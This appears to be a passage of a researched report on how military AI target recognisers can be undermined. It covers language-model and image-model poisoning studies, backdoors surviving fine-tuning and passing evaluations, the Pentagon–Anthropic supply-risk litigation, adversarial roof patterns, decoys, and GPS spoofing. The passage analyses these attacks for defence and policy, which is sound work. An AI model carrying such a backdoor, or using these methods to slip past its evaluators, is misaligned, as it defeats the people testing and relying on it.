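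Later work on language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, needed far less poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so a backdoored model would write normally until it met the phrase and then produce gibberish.

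One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers measured success by how much the unpredictability of a model's text rose after the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 points as noticeable damage, and the actual rise exceeded 200.

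Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The result also held when Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and again in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

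The study implies that an army can't assume a large dataset will make a few bad images harmless, because training fits a recogniser to its examples in much the same way as it does a language model. But the figure of 250 applies to language models. It might take fewer bad examples to corrupt a recogniser, since developers usually run the same images through training many times. It might also take more, because a phrase is identical wherever it appears, while a painted mark looks different depending on the distance, angle and light.

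The sensor also has to be able to detect the trigger. Through an ordinary wide-angle drone camera 300 metres away, a Post-it note covers less than one pixel, so a trigger for aerial use would have to be much larger. An infrared camera records heat, so a coloured patch at the same temperature as the metal around it may not show up. The traffic-sign experiment is a better guide than the language-model experiments because its detector had to find signs of different sizes in images from a moving car. But the signs were close by, and nobody was trying to hide them. Tests with physical triggers on full-size vehicles, filmed from the air in daylight and in infrared, would provide much stronger evidence.

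DARPA's *SABER*, the public page for the programme behind Bastian's diagram, treats data poisoning as a risk that researchers have confirmed in theory. It calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown".

### The supply chain of a recogniser

Few developers collect every image and train every part of a network themselves. Most use public datasets, download a base model, buy chips and perhaps pay a contractor to label pictures. An attacker can exploit any of these sources, but some require far more access than others.

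Poisoning public datasets requires the least access. An attacker can post altered images where the people who compile a dataset will find them, or publish a poisoned dataset outright. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that Kiribuchi and colleagues compare with their own list, includes publishing poisoned datasets and models. But the attacker can't choose the victim. Weapons developers may never download the images, and they probably use their own pictures for the final training, since good public images of an enemy's newest vehicles are scarce.

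A base model is a model already trained on a general task so that others can adapt it with less data. An adversary can attack through one by publishing a model good enough for people to want it, or by swapping the file on a site that developers trust. The backdoor must then survive the victim's training. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retraining its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The adapted model scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent scored by a model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the model without the backdoor.

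The backdoor survived but was much weaker, so a weapon with that fault would be degraded, though still usable. Gu and colleagues could strengthen the backdoor by changing the model's numbers directly. At one setting, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger, but it also fell to 68.3 per cent on clean signs. A stronger backdoor would therefore have a bigger effect in battle, but the victim would be more likely to reject the model as inaccurate. An attacker who publishes a general model also has to guess what its final task will be, which helps the victim.

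Someone working at the labelling contractor has much finer control over the training data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied. An infiltrator who labels vehicle pictures for an army knows what the final model is for and can change the labels for only the vehicle they want to target. To plant a backdoor, though, the infiltrator also needs pictures that contain the trigger, and a second person checking the labels may catch the false ones.

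Chips are harder to tamper with, because hiding a malicious function in a processor takes access to its design or manufacture, long before it goes into a weapon. The processor handles streams of numbers, so making it halt at a chosen signal would be easier than making it overlook one type of vehicle. The drones over Zaporizhzhia used modules from the American company Nvidia, so Russia's target recognition depended on hardware from a country that had armed Ukraine. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tampered with them. Cutting off the supply would be simpler than tampering, but it's hard to do with such a cheap and widely sold part.

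If an army retrains its recognisers on footage from its drones, the enemy can influence the training data without access to the army's computers, because the enemy appears in that footage. Armies have good reason to retrain this way, since vehicles and camouflage change during a war. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume this kind of periodic retraining in their general model of an AI system.

Suppose an army paints a distinctive stripe on all its decoy tanks and leaves them where enemy drones will film them. Enemy analysts correctly label them as decoys, and the next version of their recogniser learns that a stripe means a decoy. The army then paints the stripe on its real tanks. The recogniser now mistakes the real tanks for decoys, even though every label was correct and nobody broke into the enemy's systems. The trick fails if the analysts don't use the footage, if the recogniser learns a better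 way to tell decoys from real tanks, or if the training set already contains real tanks with stripes. The army can't check any of this in advance, so although this method needs the least access, it also gives the attacker the least assurance that it has worked.

Training a recogniser in simulation, as with the Zaporizhzhia drone, gives the enemy no direct role in producing the training data, but anyone who can alter the simulated vehicles can alter what the recogniser learns.

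### When the supplier is the risk

A supplier can disable a system without a hidden trigger. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can close the customer's account, and the software that depends on the model stops at once. If the customer runs a copy on its own machines, the copy keeps working, but the supplier can refuse to provide newer versions. A drone with its recognition model on board would work as well as before on its next flight, but over months it would miss more and more targets as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage.

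Suppliers can also change what a model will do, sometimes by accident. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it refused some of the agency's requests. Nobody had sabotaged the model, but the agency could not use it for some of its work until Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to make it usable.

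Congress has given the Pentagon power to exclude suppliers for reasons of this kind. A 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it, deny its use or degrade it. The systems covered include equipment integral to a weapon. In 2026 the Pentagon used this law and a later one against Anthropic.

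### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

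Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set a deadline of 27 February 2026. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon later told its staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days.

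Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic, set out the technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that a "black box" controlled by a hostile company might contain backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said this objection referred to a meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

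Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Claude doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

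The government later stopped relying on the risk of a shutdown in mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version. Lin found no articulable reason to expect that. She read the 2010 law as concerning covert sabotage, and did not consider a supplier an adversary for openly insisting on contract terms. She pointed out that Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process.

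The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a risk covered by the law. Katsas considered it part of the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

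The judges' questions at the May hearing help explain this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both judges suggested that unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might together be enough, whereas Lin had required some reason to expect sabotage.

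In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of the product. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will be available. This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker one for calling the current supplier a potential saboteur. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

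On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

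The evidence in the California case makes a shutdown in mid-operation implausible, but a poisoned replacement model is harder to rule out. Pentagon evaluators test each new Claude model on realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with a baseline. A backdoored model could pass these tests for the same reason that the backdoored recogniser scores 95 per cent. The same risk applies to any company that supplies a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models. Lin added that many defence software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. Anthropic stood out because the government distrusted it, but excluding one company does not protect against a backdoor in another company's model.

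## Deceiving the weapon's recognition of targets

An enemy can make a weapon's recogniser err by changing what its camera records. Unlike a backdoor trigger, this does not require earlier tampering with the training data or the supplier's computers.

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small change, *d*, that someone has chosen to make the model err. In the notation of the training sum, the attacker looks for the *d* that makes

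*L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)

as large as possible, while changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount *e*. Unlike the training program, the attacker leaves the network's numbers alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, give a more general definition, in which the limit can also apply to what a person would notice. They illustrate it with a photograph of a robin that a network recognised with 98 per cent confidence. After a change of less than 2 per cent of the brightness range in each pixel, too little for a person to see, the network put the bird in the wrong category.

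A very simple recogniser shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀.

If *s* is above zero, the answer is "tank". Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and *e* is 0.01. For one picture of a tank, *s* is +1.5.

The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers *s* by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2.0, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the recogniser no longer reports a tank.

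Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is only 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The deliberate change has a hundred times the effect because every pixel shifts the score in the same direction. A recogniser can therefore identify targets well in grainy pictures and still misidentify one in a picture that looks cleaner to a person.

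For small changes to an image, a neural network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how much the error would grow if each pixel changed slightly, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate it.

### Models the attacker has never seen

An attacker without a copy of the weapon's recognition model can train a stand-in and design the change to fool that model. The same change often fools the weapon too, which researchers call transfer.

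In the simple recogniser, suppose the stand-in's weights have the same sign as the real ones for a share *a* of the pixels. Changing those pixels lowers the real score and changing the rest raises it, so the score falls by 2.0 × (2*a* − 1). If the signs agree only half the time, as they would by chance, the score doesn't change. At 60 per cent agreement it falls by 0.4, which is 20 times the effect of random noise but not enough to hide this tank. Hiding it requires agreement above 87.5 per cent or a larger *e*. Models that learned the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so their agreement is usually better than chance.

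*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less. The researchers trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships, and attacked it with five levels of knowledge. "Architecture" means the layout of the network without the numbers set by training.

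| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| (No attack) | 73% |
| A full copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret from the attacker preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their pictures were so alike that any stand-in model trained on them would resemble the real one, so they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera. Accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. But the pictures were 32 pixels square, and the attacker could alter every pixel digitally, which someone disguising a real tank cannot do.

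Transfer is much less predictable with printable patterns. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patterns for vehicle roofs and tested them in simulated drone images. They had full access to two models, one of them a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Their pattern succeeded against that model about 15 per cent of the time. It succeeded 78 per cent of the time against a segmentation model it wasn't designed for, and less than 2 per cent of the time against a larger version of the first model. An attacker who can't test the pattern on the real weapon can't know which of these results to expect.

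### From pixels to painted metal

An enemy would have to break into a weapon to adjust the pixels of its camera image. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder with that much access could do far more damage in other ways. For most purposes, then, the enemy has to change the scene in front of the camera. One way to do this is with an adversarial patch, which can change pixels by any amount but covers only a small area, such as a vehicle's roof.

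A camera captures less of a pattern's detail from farther away. Shrestha and colleagues' pattern is 256 coloured points across and two metres wide. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the pattern spans only about 36 pixels, and finer detail blurs into an average colour. At twice the distance, it spans about 18. Detail is also lost at low angles, because a roof pattern that fully faces a drone directly overhead looks like a thin strip to a drone approaching low.

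Printers can't reproduce every colour that a computer can calculate, and glare or shadow changes the colours they do reproduce. Bad weather washes out the pattern but also hides the vehicle. In Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light cut a car detector's average precision from 56 to 34 per cent without any pattern at all. (Average precision is a score that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections.)

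Attackers can prepare for some of this variety by choosing the pattern that works best on average over many simulated distances, angles and brightness levels, but that pattern will be less effective in any one case. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on 24 images. A printable pattern fitted to a single image succeeded every time, but one pattern meant for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded on only ten images. The lower figure is the relevant one because an enemy can't know in advance exactly which image a weapon will record.

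A second type of sensor makes the weapon harder still to deceive, because a printed pattern doesn't change how a vehicle reflects radar and may not show up in infrared. But the weapon's software has to combine the sensors' data sensibly. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although it carried cameras, radar and laser ranging. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, with nobody attacking the car, the software reclassified her at least six times and discarded its record of her movement each time. If a weapon's software had the same fault, an enemy could protect a vehicle by causing the software to keep reclassifying it, without having to hide it.

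### Tests with printed patterns

Researchers disagreed about physical attacks from the start. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, report that the first experimenters printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, which weakened the effect. Another group found it weakened further when the camera moved to different angles and distances. Eykholt and colleagues addressed this problem in a road-sign study released in 2017. They photographed a real sign from many positions, added simulated variations, and used both to design posters and black-and-white stickers that made a classifier misread stop signs. Du and colleagues object that so much printing and photographing for each sign is impractical. The sign was also at ground level, close to the camera.

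The first studies of aerial images, in 2018 and 2020, were purely digital. Later tests vary widely in how closely they resemble a weapon's search for a vehicle.

| Test | Setting | Camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | Staged outdoors with real cars, some moving | Tenth-floor balcony, and a drone at 60 m | Detector's confidence fell by 25 to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, 2022 | Staged outdoors with a moving Jeep | Drone following the Jeep, mostly at about 120 m | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |
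| Woo and Lee, 2026 | Digital only | Patterns inserted into aerial photographs | Average precision fell from 56% to between 6 and 11% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated images, then printed patterns on model cars | Simulated drone at 19 to 63 m; handheld-scale photography | Up to 69% success in simulation; none in 21 photographs within the simulated range |

Du and colleagues had full access to the detector. They designed patterns using pictures of the street and car park where they would test them, then put the patterns on a sheet of about a square metre on each car's roof or on long strips around the car. The strips worked better than the roof sheet in digital tests but worse outdoors, probably because they have to line up with the car. The roof sheet cut the detector's confidence by about 70 per cent on moving cars, but by only 25 per cent on a white car in the sun.

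A detector misses a car only when its confidence falls below the threshold for reporting one. If it scores a car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a 25 per cent cut leaves the score at 0.68 and the car is still reported, while a 70 per cent cut leaves it at 0.27 and the car is missed. Part of the effect came from covering the roof with anything. In the digital tests on the street, a sheet of random colours cut confidence by 29 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the designed pattern.

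In RAND's desert test, Hartnett and colleagues had a drone photographer film 22 sequences of a Jeep driving around a property in California, with patches 1.2 metres square on its roof or on the ground nearby. They tried patterns designed to fool several detectors, but couldn't find one frame in which a patch worked. The same patterns worked when they inserted them digitally into desert images, and partly worked in close-up phone photographs, so the patterns themselves weren't faulty.

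Scale explains most of the difference. Hartnett and colleagues designed one of their patterns using satellite images in which it would have covered a square 48 metres across, then printed it about 40 times smaller. They also found that shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5 per cent of its original size was enough to undo a digital attack. Du and colleagues had matched their patterns to the real size of the sheet and the position of the camera, whereas Hartnett and colleagues used random resizing in the design of only one pattern. Unlike Du's patches, theirs were also meant to create false detections that draw the detector away from real objects.

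The RAND test is therefore good evidence that a pattern designed for one scale fails at another, but weaker evidence about an enemy who knows roughly how high the drones fly. Zhang and colleagues, who include all five of the paper's authors, give a less negative account of what appears to be the same test. They report that at a height of about 30 metres the patches made the software mark the Jeep as two separate objects, and that the effect disappeared higher up.

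In the 2026 simulations, the success rate also fell steeply with distance. With the camera nearly overhead, Shrestha and colleagues' pattern succeeded against the segmentation model it was designed for in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The pattern never succeeded when the camera viewed the vehicle from more than 60 degrees off vertical. In the successes they illustrate, the software's outline of the vehicle shrinks or breaks up, but part of it remains.

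The pattern barely worked against the four object detectors. Its raw success rates were between 3 and 7 per cent, and an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for half to nine-tenths of that. Researchers who don't run this comparison may credit their pattern with an effect that any large sticker would have.

Shrestha and colleagues then put printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to real heights. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time. The patterns hid a vehicle only once, at a shorter distance. With so few pairs, the true success rate within the simulated range could still be as high as 13 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12 per cent. The test therefore rules out a highly effective pattern under those conditions, but it was too small to show whether the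 patterns had a weak effect or none.

The main outdoor evidence that these patterns can work from above is Du and colleagues' 2021 test on three cars. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results only repeats Du and colleagues' figures. Du and colleagues' camera was on a balcony or a drone at a fixed height. The patterns failed in the RAND test, where the drone followed a moving target, which is closer to what a weapon does.

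Unlike all these cameras, an attack drone flies towards its target. At 20 metres a second, it goes from 60 to 20 metres away in two seconds, so a roof pattern like the simulated one would start to work well only at the end of a steep dive. By then the software may be tracking the vehicle by its position in earlier images and may no longer need to recognise it.

### The sceptical case

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They imagined an army searching for a valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, radar and intercepted signals. AI sorts the data and people check what it finds, while the enemy wants the AI to miss the asset.

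They first argue that the owner must either know a lot about the searchers' model or spend heavily on a stand-in for it. Their own test on tiny pictures weakens this argument a little, because the attacker with no inside knowledge did nearly as well as the one who had it. They reply that a good stand-in for a real military model would be much harder to build.

A stronger objection is that the pattern would have to be very large. A surveillance aircraft may look from 250 kilometres away, and by one estimate a pattern would then have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big to carry on a vehicle. The searchers can also enlarge or shrink each image before analysing it and compare the results, since a pattern that works at one scale probably fails at another.

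Trying to deceive radar didn't help the vehicles' owner much either. The researchers simulated metal corner reflectors, which bounce radar straight back and appear as bright spots. Placing one on each vehicle cut the recogniser's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining it on images that contained reflectors restored the figure to 56 per cent. The bright spots also draw attention to vehicles the owner wants to hide.

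Finally, they argue that simpler methods often work better. Their clearest numbers come from software that identifies who is speaking in intercepted audio. A sophisticated adversarial attack cut its accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while adding static cut it to 56 per cent and lowering the recording's sampling rate by a tenth cut it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the sophisticated attack was built to fool transcription software, but it does show that crude interference can be enough to make speaker identification unreliable.

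*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly notes that academic attacks of this kind often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world. It argues that an ordinary cyberattack on the AI is often more practical than a mathematical one for an attacker who already has access to the computers.

These arguments are convincing for surveillance from a distance, but less so for a cheap drone that comes within 50 metres of its target, carries one camera, and strikes without anyone checking the image. If the drone has no radio, its owner may never find out about the pattern and so never retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested only whether an enemy can hide something. They deliberately left out decoys, and making a weapon attack the wrong thing may be easier than hiding something from it.

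### Tyres, cardboard boxes and decoys

In August 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires to Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat signature and confuse cruise missiles that compare what their cameras see with a stored image. It added that nobody knew whether this worked.

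The following year Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", according to The Defense Post. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her remark as official confirmation of the Russians' purpose. That overstates it a little, since Business Insider reports that she didn't specifically mention the Russian aircraft. Her remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse software, but it doesn't show that they saved a bomber.

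To try this, the Russians only had to guess that a missile's designers had prepared it for aircraft that looked normal. They didn't need a copy of its software.

Eight US marines tested a detector from DARPA's Squad X programme, which was meant to spot approaching people, by trying to reach it undetected. It missed all of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box while giggling audibly, and others used trees. The story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it, and HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes the passage.

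The detector had learned to recognize people walking, and a moving box doesn't look like a person. A human guard would have noticed the box immediately. The story is one participant's anecdote, the marines knew where the detector was, and the detector wasn't a weapon. Still, eight people with no training in AI found several ways past it in about a day.

Crude methods also have some experimental support. Shrestha and colleagues tried a plain grey square of the same size as their roof pattern, which they had designed with full access to the model. In the simulated images, the square succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time and the pattern 12.7 per cent. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could therefore have achieved nearly two-thirds of the pattern's success rate. However, an ordinary printed design of the same size almost never worked against that model.

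Thermal camouflage takes more effort. In infrared, a tank usually stands out because its engine and exhaust are warmer than the ground. An insulating cover can reduce this contrast, and its owner doesn't need to know how the recognition software works. But the contrast changes as the background cools at night and warms in the sun, and an engine that runs long enough will heat the cover or vent its heat elsewhere. A cover that matches the ground in infrared may also be obvious to an ordinary camera.

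Decoys add false targets rather than hiding real ones. Suppose an army has ten launchers and puts out 30 imitations that the enemy's recogniser can't distinguish from them. If each drone picks a target at random, three in four drones hit an imitation, and the enemy has to send four times as many to hit the same number of launchers. The army only has to know what its own launchers look like to the sensor. An inflatable copy may be enough to fool a camera, but it also needs a heater to fool an infrared sensor, or metal reflectors to fool radar.

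| Method | What the attacker must know | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | The weapon's model, or enough to train a good stand-in | Specialists, computing and test flights; the printing is cheap | Works only over a narrow range of distances and angles |
| Thermal cover | That the weapon uses infrared, and how warm the background is | A cover for every vehicle | A running engine heats it; an ordinary camera may still find the vehicle |
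| Decoy | What the real target looks like to the sensor | One object per false target, and more if it must give off heat or reflect radar | The enemy may learn small differences from the real thing |
| Odd behaviour or a makeshift cover | Roughly what the training examples left out | Almost nothing | Often slow or awkward, and may fail after retraining |

Once a weapon's owner discovers one of these tricks, they can add examples of it to the training data and retrain the model, which is called adversarial training. Decoys hold up best against this because the model can learn only from differences that the sensor records, and a good copy leaves few. False targets also do the owner more harm when no person checks them. In Zhang and colleagues' surveillance example, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, while an autonomous drone that attacks a decoy destroys itself.

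### From a missed frame to a failed mission

A seeker, the part of a weapon that finds and follows the target, examines many images before the weapon strikes. If a painted pattern cuts the share of images in which the seeker recognises a tank from 95 per cent to 30 per cent, the attack may still succeed, depending on how many detections the decision rule requires.

If we assume for now that frames are independent, missing the tank in one frame doesn't change the chance of missing it in the next. The chance of missing it in all ten frames is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A seeker that needs only one detection will therefore find the tank about 97 per cent of the time, so the pattern provides almost no protection.

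If the seeker needs at least seven detections out of ten, the chance of success is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 10, of

*C*(10, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10 − *k*),

where *C*(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten frames contain a detection. This comes to about 1 per cent. Without the pattern, the same seeker would have succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, even a pattern that hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames allows one detection every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough for good software to track the vehicle. They note that this assumes errors are uncorrelated from one frame to the next.

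Real frames are far from independent, because two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the tank from nearly the same distance and angle, in the same light. If the pattern works in one, it will probably work in the next. This link may be strong, since the success rates Shrestha and colleagues reported depended heavily on height and angle, which change little between neighbouring frames.

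Suppose the seeker recognises the tank in 55 per cent of frames on half of its approaches, perhaps those with the sun behind the seeker, and in only 5 per cent on the other half. The average is still 30 per cent. In the extreme case, the pattern works in either all ten frames of an approach or none.

| Chance that the seeker succeeds | Needs one detection in ten | Needs seven in ten |
|---|---|---|
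| No pattern, independent frames | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Pattern, independent frames | 97% | 1% |
| Pattern, two kinds of approach | 70% | 13% |
| Pattern, all ten frames alike | 30% | 30% |

All three rows with the pattern have the same detection rate per frame, but the chance of success ranges from 1 to 97 per cent. An army that knows only the per-frame rate can't predict whether its weapons will work, and neither can the enemy who painted the pattern. To find out, testers have to fly complete approaches at patterned vehicles and record how the errors cluster.

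The one-detection rule makes the weapon easier to mislead. If the seeker mistakes a parked lorry for a tank in 2 per cent of frames, and its errors are independent from frame to frame, a rule requiring one detection in ten frames would make the weapon attack the lorry 18 per cent of the time. Under the seven-detection rule it would almost never do so. A designer who requires fewer detections so that the weapon can find camouflaged targets therefore accepts more attacks on decoys and bystanders.

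## False position signals and cut radio links

A weapon's camera matters only near its target. To get there, most drones depend on two kinds of radio signal. They use signals from navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), to calculate their position, and a control link to communicate with the pilot. An enemy can jam either one. Spoofing, or sending false signals, mostly threatens satellite navigation, because the format of civil GPS signals is public.

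### Why the signals are easy to drown out

A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 kilometres up, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. A jammer 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal power its signal is a million times as strong at the receiver. Receivers can partly compensate by using the satellite's known code to pick its signal out of noise, but a strong jammer nearby still defeats them. Andrew Dempster, an Australian navigation researcher, warned in 2011 that even television towers and laptops can override GPS.

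The radio link between an attack drone and its pilot is weakest near the target, when the pilot needs it most, because the drone is flying away from the pilot and towards any jammer protecting the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the link when a drone descends.

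The effect of jamming or spoofing depends on the drone. A simple one falls when it loses its radio link. VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that the pilot can switch on when interference starts. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. A drone that loses only its satellite signal can keep flying for a while using other sensors. A spoofed drone may fail to detect the false signal and fly normally to the wrong place, so its fallback mode never starts.

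### How a false signal captures a receiver

Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code along with the time. The receiver slides its own copy of the code along until the two line up, and the delay gives the distance, since radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, so each measurement has the form

measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*,

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. There are four unknowns (three coordinates and *b*), so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

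A spoofer imitates several satellites at once. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a device built at the University of Texas that listens to the real signals and produces copies that match them to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. The copies start out too faint to affect the receiver. Once they are slightly stronger than the real signals, the receiver follows them instead, and the spoofer can gradually shift their timing. The researchers count a receiver as fully captured when each false signal is either two microseconds (about 600 metres) out of step with the real one or at least ten times as powerful.

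In June 2012, researchers tested GPS spoofing on their own small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering at 18 metres, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals captured the drone's receiver at once and made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards until a safety pilot intervened. The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but the spoofing still worked because its software used GPS to estimate how fast it was climbing.

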